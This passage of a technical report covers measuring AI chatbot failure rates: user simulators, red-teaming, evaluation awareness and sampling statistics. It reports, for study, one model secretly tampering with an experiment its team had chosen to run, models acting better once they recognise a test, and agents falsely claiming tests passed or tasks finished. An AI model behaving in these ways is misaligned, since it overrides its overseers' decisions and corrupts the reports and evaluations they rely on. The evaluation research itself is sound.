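Ordinary chats show similar differences. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, described what each user was trying to do, and gave the descriptions to seven simulators. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, while GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 when playing a character suited to the task. Simulated users also gave far more praise and usually revealed more about themselves.

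All three prompted models disclosed personal information less realistically when given a detailed character written for the task than when simply instructed to act as a human user. Liu and colleagues infer that tests with simulated users may be too optimistic, but they did not measure how often the chatbot failed.

Google Research's *ConvApparel* adds that simulated users can be unusually patient and know far too much about the subject. An agent that keeps misunderstanding such a user may still finish the task, because the user never gets annoyed and has expert knowledge.

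Lack of variety among simulated users matters most for rare failures. Suppose one user in 100 phrases requests in a way that makes the model fail 1 time in 1,000, and it fails 1 time in 10 million with everyone else. The true failure rate is about 1 in 100,000. A simulator that always writes like the other 99 users would give a rate 100 times too low, even though it imitates almost everyone correctly. The gap between the two failure rates is realistic, since Angell and colleagues found a larger one between two wordings of the same request.

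### A lower score is not proof of realism

Even if simulated users are too easy on the model, the simulator that makes it do worst is not necessarily the most realistic. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model, UserLM-8b, on about 344,000 WildChat conversations to write the user's messages instead of the chatbot's. As the assistant, GPT-4o scored 74.6% on coding and mathematics tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

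Naous and colleagues interpret the lower score as a better estimate of performance with real users. UserLM-8b's messages look more human by several measures, including the variety of first messages, but the experiment had no human users for comparison. UserLM-8b also mentioned less of the information in its instructions than GPT-4o did (77% compared with 85%), so part of the drop may have occurred because UserLM-8b left out information the assistant needed.

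The τ-bench study supports this suspicion. UserLM-8b and three other models trained for user simulation or human-like behavior all produced lower success rates than human users did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated role-play instructions, not to greater realism.

They also compared simulated and human success rates on tasks of similar difficulty, sorting the tasks into five groups and averaging the gaps. Batches of people differed from one another by 8.1 percentage points on this measure. GPT-4o differed from people by 9.6 points, the smallest gap among the simulators in the main results, although its style of communication was one of the least human. An evaluator therefore has to check both a simulator's style and its success rates, because either can be close to human when the other is not.

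### Training on real conversations

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) compared failure rates directly in *DIAL*. They work mainly at Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash, and had up to 160,000 real sessions for training a simulator. A judge checked the chatbot's messages for more than 35 kinds of problem, such as dismissing the user's feelings or inventing facts.

The chatbot had a problem in 3.02% of its messages with real users. The rate was between 0.98% and 2.54% with prompted simulators, which had no special training, and between 3.07% and 3.31% with simulators trained on real sessions.

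The researchers then refined the simulator in three rounds of adversarial training.

1. The simulator produces sessions, and a detector learns to tell them from real ones.
2. Each simulated message gets a score for how much it changed the detector's estimate that the session is real. If that estimate is p_t after message t, the score is log(p_t/(1 − p_t)) − log(p_(t−1)/(1 − p_(t−1))).
3. At the messages with the highest and lowest scores, the simulator writes eight alternatives.
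4. The simulator learns to prefer the alternative that looks most real to the one that looks least real. The next round starts with a new detector.

Ordinary training on real sessions had already brought the overall simulated failure rate close to the real one. The adversarial rounds mainly improved the mix of failures and the comparison between chatbots. Across 14 chatbots, the correlation between simulated and real failure rates rose from 0.53 (95% confidence interval roughly 0 to 0.83) to 0.82 (roughly 0.51 to 0.94) after two rounds, and was 0.78 after the third. With so few chatbots, the intervals are wide, so the improvement is plausible but not certain.

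Before those rounds, the trained simulator got the overall rate nearly right but was no better at comparing chatbots than a prompted Llama model, whose correlation was 0.63. An evaluator may therefore need different simulators for judging which of two models is safer and for estimating how often a single model fails.

*AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) studied conversational search, where the user's wording determines what the system finds, and scored the results from 0 to 1. On a difficult set of questions, human queries averaged 0.016, and queries from a prompted simulator scored 0.136 higher. Telling the simulator to write briefly reduced the gap to 0.087. Training a small model on human queries reduced it to 0.014, which was not distinguishable from zero.

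On an easier set, where human queries averaged 0.080, the prompted simulator had no detectable bias. An evaluator who checked it only there would have trusted it and then badly overestimated the system on the harder questions. (The human queries came from the benchmark's organizers, so they are only a stand-in for those of ordinary searchers.)

Better prompting has not yet solved the problem. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings and tried it with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. Some behaviors became more like people's, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average gap in success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

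### Small errors over hundreds of turns

In a session, a slightly wrong user message changes the model's reply, which changes the next user message. Suppose that, after any history, the simulator's choice of message differs from a real user's by a total variation distance of at most ε. This means that the two choices can be matched so that they agree with probability at least 1 − ε. Matched sessions then stay identical for T turns with probability at least (1 − ε)^T, so the error in the per-session failure rate is at most

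1 − (1 − ε)^T.

At ε = 1%, this limit is 10% for ten turns and 95% for 300. To guarantee that a rate of 1 in 1,000 is accurate to within a tenth, ε would have to be below about 1 in 3 million for 300-turn sessions. Nobody could verify such a small ε from logs, and no simulator comes close to achieving it.

The limit is a worst case, and errors often matter less. If a customer only wants a refund, an odd message at turn 3 may have no effect by turn 10. Errors distort the estimate more when they all push in the same direction. Naous and colleagues tested how simulated users respond when an assistant can't answer a question and suggests a different topic. GPT-4o stuck to its original question 71% of the time, and UserLM-8b did so 95% of the time. If an assistant made six such suggestions in a 300-turn session, and the responses were independent, GPT-4o would still be pursuing its original question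 in only 13% of sessions, compared with 72% for UserLM-8b. The rest of the GPT-4o sessions would no longer be about the subject the evaluator wanted to test.

Simulated users can distort the estimate even more when a rare failure requires several unusual messages. For example, a failure might occur only after three short messages in a row. With the τ-bench frequencies, and assuming independence, three consecutive messages would all be short about 2.4% of the time for people and one time in a million for GPT-4o. The 29-fold error in the frequency of short messages becomes a 24,000-fold error in the frequency of the sequence.

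The evaluator can limit this distortion by starting from the first part of a real logged session. A simulator that takes over at turn 250 has to write only 50 messages to reach turn 300. But another model wrote the earlier replies, so the evaluator has to choose between a real history and one that contains the tested model's own mistakes.

### When does the user leave?

The shares w(L) in the formula for the overall rate describe how long people stay, so a simulator that ends conversations at the wrong time will get these shares wrong. Naous and colleagues tested whether simulators ended conversations at the same point as real users. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed and premature endings, UserLM-8b scored 64. Prompted models scored between 1 and 15 because they rarely ended a conversation.

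Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by drawing session lengths from logs and making the simulated user continue for that long. This gets the lengths right on average but doesn't account for why people leave. Suppose nearly all failures occur in sessions that have started to go wrong by turn 100, the chance of failure in those sessions is the same on every later turn, and the simulated user always stays for another 200 turns. If half of the real users in those sessions leave at once and the others stay for the 200 turns, the simulation gives about twice the true failure rate. If all of the real users in those sessions stay for 400 turns, it gives about half the true rate.

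Events in a session can make real users leave early or stay longer. A frustrated programmer may close a session that is going badly. But in the logs Moore and colleagues studied, people in delusional spirals stayed much longer after romantic messages.

There is little evidence about stopping in very long sessions. The conversations that Liu and colleagues collected average seven turns, and their simulations end after ten. UserLM-8b was trained on sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words, including the chatbot's replies. Using it for 300 turns would go far beyond its training.

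### Simulated users in crisis

In August 2026, Transluce published the largest independent test of how models respond to people in a mental-health crisis. It covered 77 model variants and 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The simulations produced more than 50,000 conversations of about ten turns each, for a total of over a million messages. Judges scored 14 behaviors that Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts.

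OpenAI and Anthropic helped make the simulated users more realistic. According to Axios' *Study*, the companies analyzed their users' chats and gave Transluce anonymized patterns rather than the conversations themselves.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model. For GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, the range was 69% to 82%. Every model faced the same kinds of user, so the difference is good evidence of a large improvement, at least in conversations of this length. Transluce also found almost no cases of the newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide, although some still helped with creative writing that appeared to be about the user's own suicide.

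The conversations all begin with a user in crisis, so to get a failure rate for the public, the evaluator has to multiply these figures by the share of people in that situation. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If each of them had one such conversation a week, failure rates of 2% to 36% would mean that roughly 1.4 to 25 in 100,000 weekly users received a reply that reinforced their delusions or mania.

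Even that range holds only if the simulated users resemble real people in crisis, and Transluce designed many of them as difficult edge cases. Suppose a model fails with 30% of edge cases and 1% of other users in crisis. If edge cases make up 60% of the test, the measured rate is 18%. If they make up 5% of real users in crisis, the true rate is about 2.5%. The measured rate would then be about seven times the true rate, even if the test measured the failure rate for each type of user correctly. Transluce has released data on how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental-health topics, which could help evaluators choose better weights for each type of user.

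Having about 650 conversations per model variant also makes the results look more precise than they are. If a variant never showed some behavior, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate at about 0.5% for these simulated users. But conversations with the same simulated user are not independent evidence about other people. If each of the 157 users counts once, the limit is 1.9%.

Real conversations show how much the denominator matters. Stamatis, Hull and colleagues (2026) audited more than 20,000 conversations with Ash, after warning that the relationship between simulated test sets and real use is unknown. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) describes the result. A judge flagged 800 conversations as high-risk, and Ash's own safety classifier had caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the rest and found three in which a person at high risk got neither a flag from the classifier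 nor an appropriate response. That is 0.38% of flagged conversations but only 0.015% of all conversations. (Some of the researchers work for Slingshot, and clinicians did not review the conversations that the judge had passed as safe.)

### The API and the chat app

Simulated conversations usually run through an API, while most people use a chat app, which may add its own instructions, memory of earlier chats and safety filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a study by researchers at Princeton, compared the two and found large differences, but its 56 conversations are too few to give a reliable correction factor.

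Transluce had special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study the same question. It found that models were not generally safer in the apps, apart from the banners directing people to help. The two findings are compatible, because an app can change a model's behavior a lot without making it safer overall. Evaluators therefore can't assume that an app's additional safeguards cause API tests to overstate the risk. Some older models are no longer available in the apps, so Transluce could test them only through the API.

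Differences between the interfaces may also grow with session length. By turn 200, an app that summarizes old messages or adds memories will give the model a different history from the full transcript that a simple API test sends every turn.

### When the model can tell it is a test

Evaluation awareness means a model recognizes that it is being tested. If it then behaves better than usual, the measured rate of misbehavior will be too low, even if the requests are perfectly representative.

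In 2026, OpenAI measured how often a detector classified different kinds of transcript as tests. The detector flagged 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional evaluations, but only 5.1% of replayed traffic, about the same as the 5.4% it flagged in real traffic.

The effect on the estimate depends on how the model's behavior changes. Write a for the share of sessions that the model recognizes as tests, and k for its failure rate in those sessions divided by the rate it would otherwise have. Then

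measured rate ÷ true rate = 1 − a × (1 − k).

If a model recognizes 99% of tests and fails a tenth as often in those, the measured rate is about a ninth of the true rate. If it recognizes 5% of tests, with the same drop in failures, the measured rate is about 5% too low. If recognition doesn't change its behavior, k is 1 and there is no bias. OpenAI's detector results show how recognizable the transcripts are, but they don't give a value for k.

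Replay has this advantage because people wrote the conversation and the new model adds only one reply. If a simulator continued it for another 100 turns, the advantage could disappear. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program tested this kind of problem with Petri, an automated auditing agent, in *tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little*. They built models that wrote more realistic individual user messages and let Petri use one of these models when testing for sycophancy. The complete transcripts were no harder to distinguish from real ones, because they still had harmful scenarios and an unnatural structure over several turns.

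Longer sessions probably provide more clues. For two versions of the simulator that Zhu and colleagues trained, a detector was about 53% accurate after the first turn, barely better than guessing. Its accuracy rose to 67% to 70% at turn 5 and 87% to 90% at turn 25.

Simulated sessions can become easier to tell from real ones as they get longer, even if the simulator doesn't become less realistic. If each message adds the same small amount of independent evidence, the difference between real and simulated sessions, relative to the noise, grows with the square root of the number of messages. Accuracy of 67% to 70% at turn 5 would then rise to about 84% to 88% at turn 25, close to what the researchers found. A model that reads the whole conversation could accumulate evidence in the same way, and by turn 300 even very small differences might be enough for it to tell that a session is simulated.

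A model may also become less likely to suspect a test as a session gets longer. Most tests are short, so 200 turns of dull, ordinary work may look less like a test than a single dangerous question does. An agent that summarizes its history may also lose the early clues. These studies did not measure how a model's own awareness changes with session length, so the size and even the direction of the effect remain uncertain.

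### Checking the simulator at each length

A simulator that works for ten turns may fail at 200, so an evaluator needs to check it at several lengths. Evaluators can do this with logs from a released model, although none of the studies above did it for sessions of hundreds of turns.

1. Take prefixes that end at, say, turns 10, 50, 100 and 200 of real sessions.
2. Have the simulator write only the next user message. Compare these messages with the real ones for length, tone, complaints and how often the user leaves.
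3. From the same prefixes, let the simulator and the released model continue together for 50 turns, and compare the results with what happened in the logs.
4. Use the same judge to compare the rates of fairly common failures in the real and simulated continuations.

The second step measures the simulator's error when the history is real. If the differences in the third step are much larger, errors are building up from turn to turn. The model must be the one that produced the logs, or a change in the model could look like an error in the simulator. The evaluator also needs to keep the test sessions separate from those used to train the simulator.

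This takes a manageable amount of data for common failures. If 3% of replies have a problem, about 3,200 replies at each length are enough to estimate that rate to within 10%, though somewhat more replies are needed if problems cluster in a few sessions. Zhou and colleagues also recommend having people complete a smaller set of tasks and checking whether the main conclusions stay the same.

Serious failures in the running example are much harder to check. If 1 in 1,000 long sessions fails, measuring the real rate to within 10% takes about 100,000 logged long sessions. An evaluator with that many already knows how often the old model fails and needs the simulator only for new models. The evaluator then has to assume that the simulator's errors will stay about the same when the model changes.

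Checks on common behavior can't replace this. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, real conversations averaged 7.01 turns, as did simulated ones in which GPT-5.2 played a user suited to the task. But across 16 subject areas, simulated conversations tended to be longer where real ones were shorter, with a correlation of −0.28 between their lengths.

Averages can hide even larger errors in estimates of rare failures. Suppose 1 in 1,000 users of a chatbot like Ash causes all of its most serious failures, and the simulator never imitates such a person. The simulator's estimate for those failures would be zero. But even if every reply to these users had a problem, leaving them out would lower the overall share of problematic replies only from 3.02% to 2.92%. That error of 0.10 percentage points would not stand out, because the simulators that Zhu and colleagues trained on real sessions missed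 the real rate by 0.05 to 0.29 points.

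## What do adversarially chosen dialogues say about the rate?

Red-teamers (people or models that try to make another model misbehave) write whatever seems most likely to cause a failure, whereas a user simulator is supposed to write what real people would write. Developers often keep the successful red-team dialogues as test cases. These dialogues can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen in real use.

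### Possible or frequent?

Engineers who test autonomous systems distinguish three tasks: finding a failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure (*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2020). Red-teaming began as a way to find failures. But researchers increasingly report the share of attacks that succeed and use it to compare the safety of models, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026).

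In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched simulated workplaces for serious misbehavior by AI agents. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment its team has decided to run. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly tampered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6 did something similar once, and ten other models never did in 200 runs combined.

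The 95% confidence interval for 11 failures in 20 runs is about 34% to 74%, but it applies only to more runs of the same scenario. The 20 runs don't measure how often real sessions put the model in an equivalent situation. If one in a million did, there would be 0.55 failures per million sessions, and if one in 1,000 did, there would be 550 per million. In the running example, the rate for all sessions, short and long together, is 11 per million.

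Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results. They developed the scenario by trying versions of it on a few models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a low rate for another model might only mean that nobody found the version that would make it fail.

### Why weights can't correct a search

Importance sampling corrects for an unrepresentative sample by weighting each session by its probability in real use divided by its probability under the proposal. For a dialogue found by search, the evaluator usually knows neither probability. Nobody can say how often real users would produce the same dialogue, and nobody can calculate how likely the search was to end with it, because a red-teamer tries things, revises them and discards what doesn't work.

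The success rate of a search also depends on how the researchers count successes. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The study generated 392 answers to each request for the first method and judged the most promising one, but judged only a single answer for the second. If a request has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 independent answers will be harmful, so the same model could have a success rate of 1% or 98% on the same request.

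A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. Kaur shows that finding none in test dialogues puts no upper limit on the failure rate in real use unless the evaluator can justify some link between the test dialogues and real ones. All the real failures could occur in dialogues that the test almost never produces.

If an expert sends 100 messages and chooses each one in light of the last reply, Kaur counts the whole search as one trial rather than 100. The strength of the evidence from a clean trial, one that finds no failure, depends on how often the same search would succeed against safe and unsafe models. Suppose it has a 90% chance of succeeding against an unsafe model and a 10% chance against a safe one. One clean trial then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. If the chance of success against a safe model is 85%, a clean trial lowers those odds by only a third.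 Evaluators can measure the success rate against an unsafe model by running the search on a model known to have the failure, but Kaur finds that developers almost never report this rate.

### How a hard set can reverse a ranking

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on a hard set of long dialogues in which the user keeps pressing for something the model should refuse. In real use, only 1 in 10,000 long sessions is like this.

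| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure rate on the hard set | 40% | 10% |
| Failure rate in other long sessions | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| Failures per 100,000 real long sessions | 24 | 101 |

Model A fails four times as often as the other model on the hard set but only about a quarter as often in real use. Sessions like those in the hard set add only four failures per 100,000 long sessions to Model A's total, because they are so rare. If they made up more than about 1 in 380 long sessions, Model A would also fail more often in real use. The hard set can't show whether such sessions are more or less common than that.

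OpenAI's data contain similar reversals. Williams and colleagues compared failure rates in real traffic with results on OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, which are real conversations that led earlier models to misbehave. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, help with violent wrongdoing fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies in real traffic but rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the Challenging Prompts. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, disallowed sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies in real traffic but fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the Challenging Prompts.

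For violent wrongdoing, the failure rate on the Challenging Prompts was about 51 times the real rate for GPT-5 and about 208 times for GPT-5.1, so no fixed conversion factor would have given the real rate for both models.

### Challenging Prompts against Deployment Simulation

Across three model updates, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of the change correctly in seven of the 13, about as many as expected by chance. Deployment Simulation, which replays ordinary conversations, predicted it correctly in 12.

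Three of the six wrong predictions from the Challenging Prompts were about extremism. Every model scored 0.0% on the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change, but the real rate rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The clearer problem with the Challenging Prompts is that they can't track changes in a failure they never trigger. In the ten cases where they did predict a change, they were right seven times and Deployment Simulation was right nine times, but that difference is too small to show much.

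The researchers also tried to estimate real rates from the Challenging Prompts results. For each category, they fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, relating the Challenging Prompts rate to the real rate for three earlier models. They then used the line to estimate GPT-5.4's real rate. These estimates were worse than those from Deployment Simulation in six of nine categories.

The largest relative error was for extremism, where the estimate was 0.1 per 100,000 and the real rate was 4.6. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 scored 0.0% on the hard set, so the line gave an estimate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4. The hard set gave better estimates for harassment, self-harm and violence. The line was fitted to only three points, and more models might improve the conversion. Williams and colleagues corrected an error in these estimates after seeing the real rates, so they don't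 treat the result as confirmatory. Before the correction, Deployment Simulation gave better estimates in eight of the nine categories.

### Too rare to matter, or too ordinary to notice

Jones and colleagues point out that a search for failures can mislead by finding cases too improbable to ever come up in practice. It can also miss failures because it explores the wrong kind of input or gets stuck before finding the worst cases. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that these searches tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe one, and leave the rest unexplored.

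Kaur found some evidence that common test prompts are unlike ordinary use. Prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks were roughly three times as similar to one another as to about 9,000 real user queries. The benchmark prompts might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur couldn't check this without a large public collection of such attacks.

Failures outside the test set can be more common than those in it. Williams and colleagues could compare the Challenging Prompts with real traffic in only nine of their 20 categories, and all nine were disallowed content. Those nine categories account for about 19% of the failures the judge counted in GPT-5.4's traffic. Most of the rest were less dramatic, such as inventing facts, misreporting what a tool returned or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

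Ordinary failures may matter more than dramatic ones in long agent sessions. An agent that falsely reports at turn 40 that a test passed may build on that result for the next 200 turns, even when no user is trying to make it misbehave.

### Regression toward the mean

Developers often build hard test sets from conversations in which an earlier model failed. This makes any model they test later look better than it is, including the earlier model if they retest it.

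Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 logged prefixes. The old model has a 50% chance of failing on each of 100 of them and a 1% chance on each of the others. In one run, it fails on about 50 of the dangerous prefixes and 99 of the rest. The evaluator keeps these 149 as a hard set. If the evaluator runs the old model on this set again, it will fail on only about 26 prefixes, or 17%.

Many of the 149 are there because the model was unlucky once. Statisticians call the improvement on the second run regression toward the mean. If p is a prefix's elicitation probability, then

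expected failure rate on the second run = (average of p²) ÷ (average of p),

where both averages are over all 10,000 prefixes. A new model that fails on 17% of this hard set has shown no improvement over the old one, although the old one's original score was 100%. The drop when DelusionEval reran GPT-4o on its own bad conversations probably has the same cause, at least in part.

Running the old model again gives a fairer baseline, but it leaves a second bias. Suppose the new model has the same failure probabilities as the old one, but its 100 dangerous prefixes are unrelated to the old model's. On the hard set, its expected failure rate is

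(average of p_old × p_new) ÷ (average of p_old),

which is about 1.5% here. The new model would look almost 12 times as safe as the old one, even though both fail equally often across the full log. The hard set contains the old model's weak spots and almost none of the new model's. Testing both models on a fresh random sample of prefixes avoids both biases.

OpenAI has published improvements on hard sets alongside estimated improvements in real use for its October 2025 update to GPT-5.

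| Subject of the conversation | Fall in failures on the hard set | Estimated fall in real use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 94% | about 80% |

In two of the three areas, the update looked considerably better on the hard set than in real use. For psychosis and mania, 11% of the failures remained on the hard set, while the estimate for real traffic was 35%. Regression toward the mean could explain part of the gap if OpenAI chose cases on which the previous version had failed. The new version may also have learned most from training cases that resembled the hard set.

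### What medicine does with selected cases

Medical researchers often study a rare disease with a case-control study, in which they recruit people who already have the disease and compare their histories with those of healthy people. Half of the participants may have the disease, but the researchers chose that proportion, so it doesn't show how common the disease is. The study can still show whether some exposure, such as smoking, makes the disease more likely.

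An evaluator can use the same design on logs. Suppose the evaluator collects 200 long sessions that failed and 200 that didn't. The agent's software had summarized the history in 100 of the failed sessions and in 20 of the others. The odds ratio is

(100 ÷ 100) ÷ (20 ÷ 180) = 9,

so sessions with a summary have nine times the odds of failure. This ratio would be the same whether 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 long sessions fails.

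An evaluator who knows the overall failure rate from outside the study can convert the ratio into rates. If 1 in 1,000 long sessions fails overall, then about 5 in 1,000 sessions with a summary fail, compared with about 0.6 in 1,000 without one. These rates still show only a correlation, since harder tasks may both need summaries and cause failures.

The method requires failed sessions that are typical of failures in real use, and clean sessions that are typical of the rest. Dialogues from a red-teaming search don't meet this condition. If the red-teamers concentrated on sessions with summaries, the odds ratio would be high even if summaries had no effect on failures.

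The formula for regression toward the mean also gives a way to compare two models' failure rates without knowing either rate. The evaluator collects failures by each model from the same kind of traffic, then tests each model on the other's failures. Suppose the new model fails on 2% of the old model's failures, and the old model fails on 4% of the new model's. The average of p_old × p_new appears in both percentages, so dividing the first by the second cancels it and leaves the ratio of the models' overall failure rates. The new model therefore fails half as often as the old one. But the calculation can't show whether the new model fails in 1 session in 100 or 1 in a million.

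### When two very different tests agree

Adversarially chosen dialogues don't always give misleading rankings of models. The best evidence comes from Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents scenarios and talks to the model being tested over several turns, trying to draw out misbehavior. Another model scores the transcripts. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 after testing 14 models with 111 starting instructions.

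Sheahan and Carroll compared Petri scores with a very different measure. They had models from four developers answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 whether each answer was misaligned in any way. Eleven of the models also had Petri scores, in a chart from Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026). The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

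Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri, but don't know which is right. WildChat may measure a general tendency to behave safely that also affects how models act in Petri's high-stakes scenarios. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case the agreement shows little about rare and serious failures. Leike describes automated auditing as very imperfect but the best measure of alignment so far.

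Release dates could also explain much of the agreement. Leike reports large improvements on Petri during 2025, and Sheahan and Carroll found a similar trend on WildChat. If newer models do better on both tests, the rankings will agree even if the tests measure different things. A developer choosing between two versions of one new model wouldn't get this help. (Sheahan and Carroll also worry that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI models. Changing the judge to o3 hardly affected the ranking, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.)

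WildChat is itself an imperfect guide to real use. When Williams and colleagues used it to predict which of two GPT-5 models would have the lower real failure rate in a given category, they were right 63.9% of the time. This is harder than ranking models from different developers on one overall score, and closer to the decision a developer faces before a release. The difference in difficulty may also explain why Petri's ranking looks so much more reliable than predictions from the Challenging Prompts, which compared successive models from one developer within single categories.

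A correct ranking also leaves the rate unknown. The order of 11 models would be the same if all their failure rates were 1,000 times higher. Because most of the WildChat conversations were very short, the comparison provides almost no evidence about long sessions.

### What a search can contribute

Searches are useful for discovering kinds of failure, but the rate comes from real traffic. Once red-teamers have found a kind of failure, the evaluator can write a judge for it and count how often it occurs in logs or replayed conversations.

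The dialogues from a search can also make other methods more efficient. They may contain warning signs that the evaluator can build into a progress score for splitting. The evaluator can also use them to help design a proposal for importance sampling, with defensive sampling to guard against failures that the search missed.

An adversarial search can help estimate a rate if the evaluator also measures how common similar sessions are and how often the model fails in them. Suppose red-teamers find that a coding agent tends to report tests it never ran when the user mentions a deadline. In the logs, users mention a deadline in 2% of long sessions, and the new model fails in 1% of a random sample of those. Such sessions then account for 20 failures per 100,000 long sessions, a fifth of the 100 in the running example.

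The failure rate within the group has to come from a random sample. If the model failed in 60% of the red-teamers' own dialogues about deadlines, using that figure would give 1,200 failures per 100,000 sessions, which is 60 times too many. The evaluator also has to define the group by something that appears in both failed and successful sessions, because a group such as "sessions in which a deadline led to a false report" would contain only failures.

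Converting a failure rate on hard cases into a rate across all messages can be difficult, as OpenAI's figures show. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and its updated GPT-5 failed 8% of the cases in the corresponding hard set. Multiplying these gives 0.8 failures per 100,000 messages. Williams and colleagues later found a higher rate for GPT-5.4, which reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs in 5.2 per 100,000 replies, even though OpenAI's choice of difficult cases should have made the first figure too high. The comparison is rough because the models, judges and definitions differ, but one possible reason for the gap is that many failures occur in conversations that the 0.01% leaves out.

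OpenAI also built a set of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, based on real situations and selected because they were likely to cause failures. It estimates that its latest models at the time were over 95% reliable in long conversations. As with the red-teamers' dialogues about deadlines, no one can estimate a rate from this set until someone has counted and sampled similar sessions in real use.

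## How can the parts be combined into one rate with an error bar?

An evaluator can sort sessions into groups by length, measure the failure rate in each group with whatever method suits it, and average the results into one overall rate, weighting each by the group's share of real use. The error bar is harder to get right, because another source of error is often larger than chance.

### How many of the sessions should be long?

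Statisticians call this design stratified sampling and the groups strata. If stratum h makes up a share w_h of real use and has a failure rate r_h, and the evaluator tests n_h sessions from it, the estimated overall rate is

p̂ = Σ w_h × (failures in stratum h ÷ n_h),

and its variance is

Σ w_h² × r_h(1 − r_h) ÷ n_h.

The evaluator can choose the sample sizes. Adding one session to stratum h reduces the variance by about w_h² × r_h(1 − r_h) ÷ n_h². If this reduction were larger in one stratum than another, moving a session there would improve the estimate, so the best allocation makes the reduction equal across strata. Each n_h is then proportional to w_h × √(r_h(1 − r_h)), a rule called Neyman allocation.

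In the running example, this product is 0.01 × 0.0316 = 0.000316 for long sessions and 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099 for short ones, which sum to 0.001306. Long sessions should therefore make up 0.000316 ÷ 0.001306, or 24%, of the sample, although they are only 1% of real use. With n sessions in total, the variance is 0.001306² ÷ n, about 6.4 times smaller than with plain sampling.

The rule depends on the failure rates the evaluator wants to measure, but a rough guess from a pilot test or an earlier model is good enough. Any share of long sessions between 10% and 50% still reduces the variance at least fivefold.

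### Long sessions cost more

This calculation assumes that every session uses the same amount of resources, but a long session in the example has 60 times as many turns as a short one. If c_h is the amount of resources a session in stratum h uses, the best n_h is proportional to w_h × √(r_h(1 − r_h)) ÷ √c_h. If we measure resources in turns, long sessions should make up only 4% of the sample. The table compares designs that all measure the overall rate to within 10%.

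| Design | Sessions | Share that are long | Turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sampling | 9.1 million | 1% | 72 million |
| Best if every session costs the same | 1.4 million | 24% | 108 million |
| Best if every turn costs the same | 2.9 million | 4% | 49 million |

The design with the fewest sessions uses the most turns, and even the design that uses the fewest turns saves only about a third of the work.

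To reduce the number of turns further, the evaluator needs to use splitting or importance sampling within the strata. In the earlier example in which every failure follows two visible concessions, splitting measured the long-session rate with about 1/37 as many turns. Using it for the long stratum would reduce the total from 49 million turns to about 8 million, about 70% of them in short sessions. If importance sampling then made the short stratum ten times as efficient, the total would be about 2 million. These estimates assume that splitting works as well on actual sessions as it does in the ideal case, and that importance sampling works as well on them as it does on single responses.

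Each stratum can use a different method because the formula needs only an estimate and a standard error from each. If the estimates are independent, the squared standard error of the combined rate is the sum of the strata's squared standard errors, each multiplied by w_h².

An evaluator with a limit of 35 million turns might run 100,000 long sessions and one million short ones. If 100 long sessions and one short session fail, the estimate is 1.1 failures per 100,000 sessions. The standard error is 13% of that estimate, which gives a 95% interval of 0.8 to 1.4 under the normal approximation. But one short failure is too few for that approximation, and exact limits for the counts give about 0.9 to 1.6.

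### Most flags can be false

That interval assumes a perfect judge. Suppose instead that the judge flags 90% of failed sessions (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of safe ones (its false-positive rate). If 1 in 100,000 sessions fails, a million sessions contain ten failures. The judge flags nine of them, along with about 1,000 safe sessions. More than 99% of the flags are false, and the flagged rate is about 100 times the true rate.

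Stratifying helps here too. Among 100,000 long sessions, the same judge would flag 90 failures and about 100 safe sessions, so nearly half of its flags would be correct.

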